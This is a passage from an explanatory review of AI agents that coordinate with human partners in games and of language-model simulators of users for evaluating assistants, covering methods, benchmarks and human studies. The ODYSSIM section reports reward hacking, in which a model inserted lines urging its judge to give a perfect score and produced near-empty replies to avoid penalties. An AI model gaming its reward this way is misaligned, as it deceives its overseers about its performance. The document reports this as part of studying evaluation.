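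$$P(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The anchor $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is usually a clone, and gives the probability that a person would choose $a$. $Q(a)$ is the expected score after $a$, which a search estimates by playing out many possible continuations. $\lambda$ sets how much a better expected score can outweigh the anchor's probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player can give a familiar hint or play an unusual card. The clone gives the hint a probability of 0.9 and the card 0.1. The search expects a final score of 17 after the hint and 20 after the card. Then

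$$\frac{P(\text{card})}{P(\text{hint})}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{(20-17)/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=10$ this ratio is 0.15, so the probability of playing the card is 13%, barely more than under the clone. With $\lambda=1$ the ratio is 2.23 and the probability rises to 69%. In cooperative games, always taking the most probable action works better than sampling actions according to their probabilities. A player that does this would give the hint at $\lambda=10$ and play the card at $\lambda=1$.

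piKL3 uses this idea at three points:

1. **Building the partner.** Because an ordinary clone averages out differences in skill, the researchers applied the rule with $\lambda$ around 1, 2, 5 and 10 to generate 250,000 new games, then trained a new clone on them that takes the value of $\lambda$ as an input. This gave them partners of several strengths. Paired with itself, the original clone averaged 19.7 points out of 25, and the new one between 21.8 and 22.7.
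2. **Training the agent.** The agent learns a best response to these partners, but with a small bonus for moves that people often make. When two moves are about equally good, it picks the more human one.
3. **Playing.** During a real game, the agent searches ahead before each move, with its own trained policy as the anchor and $\lambda=2$. The search mainly catches blunders in positions that training did not cover.

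The researchers compared piKL3 with the standard method from 2019, a plain best response to the original clone. In their first experiment, 56 players of mixed ability each played with a human expert, the plain best response and piKL3, in random order and without knowing which was which. The experts had all played *Hanabi* for more than 500 hours. Players averaged 14.5 points with the human experts, 16.7 with the plain best response and 17.2 with piKL3. A team that loses all three lives scores 0, which lowers the averages.

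The paper reports that both programs outperformed the experts, but the evidence is modest because each of these averages has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. When the other player was also an expert, though, human experts did better, averaging 23.1 points to piKL3's 19.3. Expert players share well-known conventions, and most play on websites other than the one that supplied the training data.

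The half-point difference between the two programs was well within the margin of error, so the researchers invited experts to alternate between them for up to 20 games each. The plain best response averaged 21.2 points over 111 games, and 22.5% of those games were perfect. piKL3 averaged 22.2 points over 113 games, and 31.9% were perfect. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance (p = .097 and p = .058). The researchers did not have the resources to test the three steps separately, so even if the improvement is real, its source is unknown.

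However, scores with a clone can substantially overstate how well an agent plays with people. The plain best response averaged 23.2 points with the clone it had trained with, 6.5 more than with the 56 players.

The same approach has had a clearer success in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's support to gain it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a method related to piKL to train agents for the version without messages in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two of these agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. The result shows that an agent can stay close to human habits and still play well, but it doesn't measure partnership alone, because *Diplomacy* also rewards outdoing the other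 players.

### Varying the kitchen

All the *Overcooked* methods above train an agent for one kitchen at a time or for the five standard ones. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did the reverse of Fictitious Co-Play and varied the kitchen while keeping a single partner. If $S(\text{partner},\text{agent},m)$ is the pair's score in kitchen $m$, a population method maximises

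$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{partner}}\big[S(\text{partner},\text{agent},m)\big]$$

for a fixed $m$. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation or CEC, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[S(\text{agent},\text{agent},m)\big].$$

This is ordinary self-play, except that each game takes place in a newly generated kitchen. The generator can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens and checks that the cooks can reach what they need.

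Jha and colleagues use a small game to explain why training in new kitchens prepares an agent for new people. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points for standing on different green squares. In a fixed grid, self-play agents learn an arbitrary rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every game, no such rule works for long, and the agent has to look at where its partner is heading. The CEC agent scored 0.931 on an unfamiliar grid with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.955 for perfect adaptation.

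In *Overcooked*, people scored higher with CEC, which trained only by playing with itself, than with agents from population-based training, and they rated it a better teammate than every other method. Gessler and colleagues also found that an agent trained only with itself could learn to play with others when they started its training games from varied situations.

Changing the environment doesn't remove conventions altogether, though. Zhang and colleagues tested CEC on a task in which two agents must choose the same one of two goals. CEC coped with goals in new places, but its score fell when it met an unfamiliar partner. Their own method, CECP, varies both the environment and the partners. It trains six self-play agents across generated kitchens, keeps an early, a middle and a late version of each, and then trains a new agent with these 18 partners, also in generated kitchens. The new agent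 must also predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move.

The 73 people in their study each played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents: CECP, CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which earns a reward for identifying its partner. CECP scored highest in both kitchens, although it had never trained in either and four of the other agents had. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not include an agent trained with a human clone, so it does not help settle the dispute over human data.

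To check whether the agent was adapting, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify from its internal activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late version. The classifier became more accurate as the game went on. In games with people, it gave the highest rating to those who reported the most *Overcooked* experience, though ratings and experience matched only loosely. The agent's behaviour also varied with its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion, one pot needs one more onion, and a nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to fill the other, but with a weak partner it tends to finish the nearly full pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

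Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get some of the effect of a new kitchen without building one. They pick a situation $\tilde{s}$ that has come up in play and penalise the practice partner for approaching it. In the simplest form, the partner's reward becomes

$$\tilde r = r-\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{next state}=\tilde s],$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\alpha$ the size of the penalty and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the partner enters the blocked state and 0 otherwise. In practice the penalty grows as the partner gets closer. A partner that loses points for using the left-hand corridor learns to go round by the right, and still makes soup. The method gradually stops blocking situations that the task can't do without, such as picking up a plate. The agent itself has no penalty and practises half the time with these partners and half with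 copies of itself.

Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of the five kitchens. The state-blocking agent had the highest score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per delivery. It averaged 2.9 deliveries per game with people, compared with 2.1 for MEP, 1.4 each for GAMMA and Fictitious Co-Play, and 1.2 for plain self-play. A much simpler method called E3T, which trains an agent with a copy of itself that makes random moves 30% of the time, averaged 2.6. This is more evidence that erratic behavior can make a partner useful for practice, even if the partner isn't much like a person.

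Fictitious Co-Play clearly beat self-play in 2021 but was barely ahead of it in this comparison, after 30 million timesteps of training instead of a billion. Kang and colleagues also tuned their method separately for each kitchen. Their agent may well be the best of the seven, but the size of its lead depends on how well they trained the other six.

### Do clones and people rank agents alike?

Games with people are slow and expensive, so most researchers choose between agents by pairing them with clones. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked whether this ranks the agents correctly by having both people and clones play with the same five agents in two kitchens. The agents were self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, HSP (Yu and colleagues' method) and COLE, which keeps updating its set of partners during training.

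| Agent | Coordination Ring: people | Coordination Ring: clones | Counter Circuit: people | Counter Circuit: clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEP | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| HSP | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For five agents it equals $1-6\sum d^2/120$, where $d$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The correlation between the clones' ranking and people's is 0.90 in Coordination Ring and 0.60 in Counter Circuit. The clones identified the weak agents in both kitchens, but in Counter Circuit they ranked people's favourite third. Yu and colleagues had seen the same thing using the same method and kitchen, which makes it less likely to be chance.

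Other programs can be less useful than clones as test partners for predicting how well agents play with people. When Wang and colleagues used self-play agents as the test partners, the correlation with the human rankings in Counter Circuit fell to 0.10. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 224 points over the five kitchens and E3T agents 126 when paired with unfamiliar agents trained by the same method. With people, however, E3T delivered nearly twice as many soups. Wang and colleagues did better with partners trained to favour particular actions and chosen so that each called for a different response. These gave correlations of 0.90 and 1.00 with the human rankings, though only for five agents in two kitchens.

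The two 2026 studies look more favourable to clones, since CECP and state blocking each came first with both clones and people. But this is an easy test when one agent is far ahead, and developers usually need to choose between agents that perform similarly.

Neither of those studies used clones to rank an agent that had itself trained with a clone. Liang and colleagues left such agents out of their main clone-based comparison because, they argued, these agents can easily exploit the measure and get scores that are a poor guide to how well they play with people. An additional test supports this concern. In Counter Circuit, the clone-trained agent scored about the same as GAMMA's human-adjusted agent when each played with a clone made from separate recordings, but with people it scored 53.5 while GAMMA's agent scored 91.1.

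An agent trained with a clone can still lose when the test partner is a clone. In Strouse and colleagues' study, Fictitious Co-Play outperformed the clone-trained agent even in that test. A result from testing with a clone is therefore more credible when the clone-trained agent does worse.

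## How is a language model made to act like a user?

A simulated user has to write whole messages. Most developers get these messages by instructing an ordinary assistant model to act as a user (a *role-played user*). Others train a model on messages that real users wrote (a *fine-tuned user simulator*).

Yao and colleagues originally used GPT-4 to play the customers in τ-bench. Its prompt contains the hidden instruction, such as the one describing Mei Davis, and the customer's conversation with the agent so far. The prompt leaves out the agent's database calls and their results, so the simulated customer learns only what the agent tells her.

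In an invented conversation, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who writes that she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest ones. The agent asks who she is, and she gives her name and postcode. It looks up her order and explains that the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. She asks how much each would save her, and the agent answers $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange. She replies, "return then". The agent asks her to confirm, she does, and it records the return. When it asks whether she needs anything else, the simulator writes the stop marker.

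Under the original check, the agent earns the reward only if it changed nothing else in the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

This kind of check works only if the customer's wishes lead to exactly one correct outcome. If the instruction didn't state that Mei Davis prefers the bigger saving, she might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next. Yao and colleagues therefore tried out each instruction with an agent, read the conversation and rewrote the instruction until they found no ambiguity. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible or have no single right answer after these and later revisions. Even when a task is sound, the simulator may ignore the stated preference and ask for the exchange, and an agent that then makes the exchange scores 0.

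τ-bench now includes telephone support too, where the customer has a separate set of tools and the agent must explain how to use them. There, the simulator has to act as well as talk.

### Why a good assistant makes an odd user

Companies train assistants to give complete, well-organised and accommodating answers, but users often do the opposite. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) points out that people type as little as they can, rarely state everything they want at the start, and usually leave without saying they have finished.

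A model playing a user can slip back into acting as an assistant in the middle of a conversation. Naous and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who asks a multiple-choice question. The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who needed help presumably wouldn't know the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to give one about 61% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 20%.

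Results from Naous and colleagues show that a developer can't count on a stronger assistant to simulate users better. They conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but their evidence for this is mixed, since GPT-4o wrote more varied opening messages than GPT-4o-mini.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause inside the model. They gave a model 720 real conversations and had it reflect on each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then computed the average difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases:

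$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\big(h(d,\text{user})-h(d,\text{assistant})\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of conversations and $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the network as the reflection begins. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, its topic should largely cancel out, leaving a direction $v$ that represents being the user. This direction pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits measured, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative, though only modestly.

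Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes makes it sound more like a user. When prompted to ask for help with flat-pack furniture, the unaltered model listed the steps the assistant should take, including organising the parts and tools, whereas the altered model wrote only a request for help.

The adjustment is hard to control, though. Jeong and colleagues showed the model 735 real conversations and had it predict when the user would leave. A strong adjustment made the model predict a departure in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but did not make it much better at predicting when. It picked the right turn in at most 6% of conversations, whatever the strength of the adjustment.

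### Instructions that produce bad acting

Changing a prompt, unlike changing activations, doesn't require access to the model's internals. Suh and colleagues, for instance, prompted one of their simulators with a description of a typical user who makes occasional mistakes and minimises effort. Many τ-bench instructions, including Mei Davis's, also specify the user's mood.

Such descriptions can produce caricatures. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared how different models followed the τ-bench instruction "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." When GPT-5-mini played the customer, emotional and behavioural directions increased the average message length from 514 to 1,218 characters.

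Zhu and colleagues then removed these directions from the tasks but kept the facts. The agent's average success rate in the shop tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, and it improved with all six models they tried as the customer. Success in the airline tasks barely changed. A shop score therefore depends partly on how theatrically the simulator acts, so developers who use different simulators can't safely compare their results.

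Zhu and colleagues instead copy habits from real users. They started with WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o write a profile for each of 7,275 users. A profile contains up to 15 commands, usually with examples from the person's own messages. One command is to request more options when unsatisfied, with the example "share 10 more". The examples show the model how far to take each habit, which should prevent the exaggeration that a phrase like "extremely distraught" can lead to.

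They tested this by simulating 600 real conversations with and without the profiles. GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects, and the average match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way. For the other four respects, which concern style and manner, the average rose from about 7% to 33%.

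Even 33% is probably too high. Zhu and colleagues removed any examples that came from the test conversation but kept the commands. In 530 of the 600 cases, GPT-4o had written those commands partly or entirely from the conversation the simulator had to imitate.

Adding randomly chosen profiles to the τ-bench tasks lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points on the airline tasks and 3.5 on the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues interpret this drop as realistic difficulty. Some failures fit that interpretation. In one, a terse customer wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed" and the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two. But in another, the task required the customer to insist on a refund five times, and a simulator with an agreeable profile gave in at once. The agent's score fell even though it was the simulator that had not followed the task.

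The profiles also limit the simulator to people in the collection, who tend to be young and educated and were chatting with an AI system rather than trying to return a water bottle. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tries to simulate users beyond those recorded, much as GAMMA did for game partners. Its method learns a compressed representation of how users vary, samples new points from it and turns each into commands for the simulator.

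### Searching for better instructions

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) automates the writing of these descriptions with a method called *Persona Policies*. A persona policy is a passage of text, added to the simulator's prompt, that changes how the user communicates but not what they want. A computer program generates ten such users for each task, and a language model repeatedly rewrites the program:

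1. The current program generates its users, and each of them talks to the agent.
2. The method reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back.
3. It scores these numbers against those from real conversations.
4. A language model reads the scores and extracts from the best and worst conversations, then edits the program.

One part of the score is human-likeness, the probability that a trained classifier gives to the conversation's user being a person. By itself, this could reward ten copies of the same convincing customer. The other part is *coverage*:

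$$\text{coverage}=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{1}{2d}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{h\in H}\min_{f\in F}\lVert h-f\rVert+\operatorname*{mean}_{f\in F}\min_{h\in H}\lVert f-h\rVert\Big]\Big).$$

$H$ is the set of real conversations, $F$ is the set of simulated conversations for a task, and $d$ is the average distance between two real conversations. Coverage falls when some real users have no similar simulated user, and also when a simulated user is unlike any real one.

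The search began with general traits such as terseness and frustration and ended with specific instructions, such as leaving order numbers out of the opening message or answering only one of the agent's questions at a time. In a blind test with 87 shop conversations, people judged these simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the benchmark's usual simulated customers.

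The score can still miss important differences. The classifier learned to tell real users from the default simulator, so it may easily mistake a new kind of unrealistic user for a real one. The coverage term is partly meant to prevent this, but it uses the same 19 numbers. On WildChat conversations, the classifier gave the evolved users an average human-likeness of 0.990, as high as for real people. But a closer comparison of average behaviour gave them 49.7 out of 100, against 81.4 for real people. They were also no better than the default simulator at asking for clarification as people do.

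A small experiment also tested whether the method helps with training. One agent learned from successful conversations with the default simulator, and another from a mixture that included Persona Policies users. In 239 chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. If the chats were split about evenly, that gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about six points. The difference in unwanted actions, 10.2% compared with 18.6%, is somewhat stronger evidence that the mixture helped.

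### Training on the user's side of the conversation

All these methods still ask an assistant to act. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's messages from the start. They took 343,951 WildChat conversations and reversed the usual roles, so that the model predicts what the person wrote and the assistant's replies are part of what it reads. For a conversation with $K$ user messages, training minimises

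$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\log p_\theta\big(u_k\mid g,\,u_1,a_1,\ldots,u_{k-1},a_{k-1}\big),$$

where $u_k$ and $a_k$ are the user's and assistant's $k$-th messages and $g$ is a short summary of what the user wants. The extra item, $u_{K+1}$, is a marker that ends the conversation, so the model also learns when people leave. This is behaviour cloning, with words in place of kitchen moves.

The summary $g$ has to be vague, because the simulator just repeats a complete one, but a developer needs some summary to direct the simulator to a particular task. Naous and colleagues also found that training worked better when it started from a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant.

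UserLM was much better than role-played users at predicting where real conversations ended. When the assistant asked the user for the answer, UserLM stayed in its role 94% of the time. When the assistant suggested something else, UserLM kept to its original request 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. However, these last two tests have no human comparison. Real people sometimes accept a suggestion, so a simulator that never did would be unrealistic.

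Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% with UserLM. They describe the lower figure as more realistic. UserLM varied its wording and pace more than GPT-4o did, but it also far more often added demands not in the task, such as forbidding Python's built-in functions for finding a minimum or maximum. No real people attempted these tasks, so the experiment shows that UserLM is harder to help, but not whether real users are hard to help in the same way.

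The training objective rewards assigning high probability to the exact words a person wrote. It has no term for pursuing the goal sensibly over several turns. During training, the model always sees a real conversation up to the message it is predicting. In use, it continues from its own earlier messages, so small errors can build up as they did for the cloned cooks. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on WildChat without any guidance about the user or goal ended conversations after 3.6 turns on average, compared with 4.3 for real users. A role-played user with a persona and a goal averaged 7.9 turns.

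### Rewarding a message that could pass for the person's

Someone who gets an unhelpful answer might rephrase the question, complain or change the subject. The recorded conversation contains only one of these replies, and UserLM's training objective counts only that one as correct. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reward any reply that could plausibly have come from that person.

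Their method, *Turing-RL*, first fine-tunes a model on real replies and then improves it by reinforcement learning. For each reply, a judge model sees the person's earlier messages, the conversation so far, the real reply and the simulated one. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

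A score of 4 means the judge can't tell the model's reply from a real one, and scores above 5 earn no extra reward. Wang and colleagues added this limit because, in early experiments, the model learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

Two other rewards served as comparisons for Turing-RL. One scores how well a message covers the same points as the real reply, which favours the right content but does not make the message sound like the person. The other scores the model's reasoning by how much more probable it makes the real reply, so it still depends on one recorded answer. When people tried to pick the real reply from a pair, they chose Turing-RL's 57% of the time in chat conversations, compared with 50% for the content reward and 49% for fine-tuning alone. On Reddit, they chose Turing-RL's 50% of the time, which was no better than the content reward's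 52% but well above fine-tuning's 41%.

A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. The 57% result is slightly above that, even allowing for its 5-point margin of error. By the reasoning behind the cap, Turing-RL may be writing what people *expect* a user to write, while real users are odder. The method also scores one reply at a time, following a real conversation, and does not reward a simulator for staying consistent over a whole conversation of its own or for reacting correctly when an agent does something unusual. Wang and colleagues tested their chat-trained model on task-oriented conversations, where it still sounded the most human of the three models compared, but they did not measure whether it pursued the task.

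In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a wider range of behaviour. They gathered 62 datasets with 21.4 million interactions, including chats, online discussions, role-play and psychology experiments. Where a dataset did not describe the speaker, a language model wrote a description from only the first 60% of the conversation, so the description couldn't reveal how the conversation ended. The researchers trained a base model on all the data, then used reinforcement learning to make a separate specialist model for each of 23 tasks. Finally, they trained the model from the first step on the specialists' best answers. The resulting model, OSim, averaged 64.6 on the 23 tasks, similar to much larger commercial models such as GPT-5.5.

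That average covers different skills, from guessing what a character believes to writing an email in someone's style, and each has its own reward. Some of the rewards were easy to cheat. In one role-play task, a model judge rated how well two characters got on, and the specialist started adding lines to its dialogue saying the relationship deserved a perfect score. This happened in 20% to 25% of its outputs until Zhou and colleagues added a penalty. In another task, the judge subtracted points for mistakes, so the specialist gave replies like "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing to get wrong. They fixed this partly by rewarding replies of a similar length to the real ones.

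To spot such tricks, they tracked output length during training and how often the model tried to sway the judge. Tricks that don't show up in those statistics could remain, and on the tasks with a model judge, the final test used the same judge setup as the training. τ-bench is a more independent check because its customer-service conversations were not in the training data. On average, OSim reacted to the agent's mistakes and messages there almost exactly as real customers did, scoring 93.2 against their 93.5. But DeepSeek-V3.1, an ordinary assistant model playing the customer, had a slightly higher overall score, so special training does not guarantee that a simulator will beat a well-chosen role-playing model.

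### Agents built from interviews

A *generative agent* is a language-model character with a profile and a memory. The design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which put 25 such characters in a simulated town called Smallville. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) outlines how these characters work. The program records what the character observes and retrieves the memories relevant to its current situation. From time to time, it has the language model *reflect*, or draw general conclusions from those memories, and stores the conclusions as new memories. It also makes a rough plan, fills in the details, and has the character act or start a conversation.

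This lets a character behave consistently over a period too long to fit in one prompt. During the simulation, the share of pairs of characters who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. When the researchers asked the characters whom they knew, only 6 of 453 answers were made up. However, the researchers aimed for believable behaviour, and none of the characters represented a real person, so their behaviour couldn't be checked against a real person's actions.

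Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built agents that each represent a real person. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans, who also answered surveys and took part in experiments. The researchers gave a language model what each person had said and had it predict that person's answers. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again.

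The agents' best-known result is 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this does not mean that they gave the right answer 85% of the time. It is a ratio:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{how well the agent matches the person's answers}}{\text{how well the person matches their own answers two weeks later}}.$$

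An agent's score is the share of a person's answers it gets right, divided by the share that person repeats when asked again. To use invented numbers, if people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that gets 68% right scores 85%. If they repeat only 60%, an agent needs only 51% right for the same score. The adjustment is fair because we can't expect a simulator to predict people better than they predict themselves. But agents that knew only people's demographic details already scored about 70%, so the two-hour interview added about 15 points.

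Companies already sell survey answers from simulated people. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of them to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile, which makes them, reports that they are 85% to 99% accurate, but critics dispute the idea of surveying simulated people.

A model that simulates survey respondents accurately may still be a poor training partner for an assistant. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) notes that training a dialogue system and evaluating one place different requirements on a simulator. Answering a survey differs even more from both, because the questions are fixed in advance and don't depend on the respondent's answers. An assistant in training chooses what to say next, so it can lead the simulator into situations that no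 survey or interview covered.

The normalised score also doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. People change their answers partly at random, and those changes mostly average out over thousands of practice conversations. A simulator's errors can all be in the same direction. If an agent built from Mei Davis's interview gets 15% of her answers wrong because it always makes her too trusting, its score may look excellent, but an assistant can earn reward from that trust in every conversation. And although her survey answers might show what she thinks of the shop's refund policy, they would not show what she does when the shop's agent asks for her order number a third time.

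## How do simulated users differ from real ones?

Two 2026 studies had real people play the customer in τ-bench and compared them with simulated customers. In both, the simulated customers behaved differently from the people, and the agent succeeded more often on average when the customer was simulated. The studies differ on whether this holds for the hardest tasks.

### Four differences in behaviour

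For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 US residents online to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey about it. Thirty-one language models played the same customers with the same agent. Three groups of people each covered every task, so the researchers could measure how much one group differs from another. They compared people and simulators along four dimensions.

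*Communication style* covers features such as length and politeness. In one task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the user, answered, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", then said that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

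*Information pattern* describes how much users reveal and how early. GPT-4o, playing the user, finished the same task in three turns, while the participant took eight because they gave details only when asked. UserLM, the simulator trained on real users' messages, averaged 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers) per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

*Clarification* covers how users express doubt and ask questions. When simulating a user, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. A human participant who wanted to swap a luggage set for a red one asked, "Is that even possible?" In the same task, GPT-4o wrote that it was crossing its fingers and might be "cursed with bad luck today".

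*Error reaction* covers anger, accusations and changes of plan. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, a participant typed "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking in the meantime. It changed its plan in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. This measure is rough because the researchers counted these reactions in all messages, including those that did not follow an error.

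### How the differences become one score

For each feature, the researchers compared the simulator's average $M$ with the human average $H$ using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its messages, while people did in 15.3%. A feature's score is twice the smaller average divided by the sum of the two, times 100, so equal averages score 100. GPT-4o scores 47.6 for politeness ($100\times 30.6/64.3$) and only 6.7 for very short messages. A dimension's score is the average of its features' scores. Because the formula compares only averages, a simulator could score 100 for politeness by making every customer equally polite, as long as the average matched that of real people.

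The fifth component, *outcome calibration*, concerns whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent succeeded across all the simulators, and calculated

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|p_{\text{sim}}(b)-p_{\text{people}}(b)\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at level $b$, and the two $p$ terms are the agent's success rates at that level. In an invented example, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks with the simulator and 70% with people. It succeeds on 20% of the hard tasks with the simulator and 40% with people. The overall success rate is 55% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.20 because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

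The last component compares survey answers. It is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's ratings of the agent and people's, as a percentage of the rating scale. The *User-Sim Index* is the average of all six:

$$\text{USI}=\tfrac16\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}\big).$$

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another. About two-fifths of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from communication style, and almost a quarter from the survey ratings. Its outcome score was 88.1, not far below the 91.9 for people. For a developer who only needs realistic success rates, this simulator might therefore be more useful than its overall score suggests.

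Stronger general-purpose models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheap model, scored 72.1. OpenAI's models were a partial exception, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

Instructing a simulator to avoid these faults didn't fix them either. In a small test with 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as real people are, but it sounded uncertain in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people, and showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

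### Success rates, ratings and rewards

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with the four simulators trained to imitate people or users than with real people. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attributed this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions, since these models also scored fairly low for realism.

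They argue that simulators make the job easy by volunteering information, putting up with mistakes and never getting properly frustrated. Later evidence casts some doubt on the first reason. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked whether simulated users kept to their private instructions while a GPT-5.5 agent worked through 375 business tasks. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on whether the agent succeeded, though successful runs with early disclosure used about one fewer tool call. Early disclosure may therefore affect what an agent practises more than how often it earns the reward.

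Simulators also tended to rate the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated its human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use it again. But GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as successful, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would not correct them.

τ-bench's automatic reward matched people's opinions poorly too. Participants judged 71% of the conversations that earned a 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that earned a 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement is reasonable. If the shop's policy forbids a request and the agent correctly refuses, the agent earns a 1 and the customer still leaves empty-handed. A customer also can't see the database, so he or she may be happy with an exchange that the agent recorded wrongly.

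But the reward was also almost unrelated to the quality of the service. Ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and the other survey questions were nearly the same whether the agent received a reward of 0 or 1. An agent trained on this reward would learn very little about which kind of service people prefer.

### Who the simulated customer represents

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four tasks with a GPT-4o agent, drawn from a set of 18 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks. The researchers removed customers' names and personalities from the instructions so that participants would behave more like themselves.

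Before involving people, they changed only the model that played the customer and ran all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference of almost nine points is as large as many differences between competing agents. The effect has not shrunk with newer models. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, changing the simulated user moved the GPT-5.5 agent's average reward by 15.2 points.

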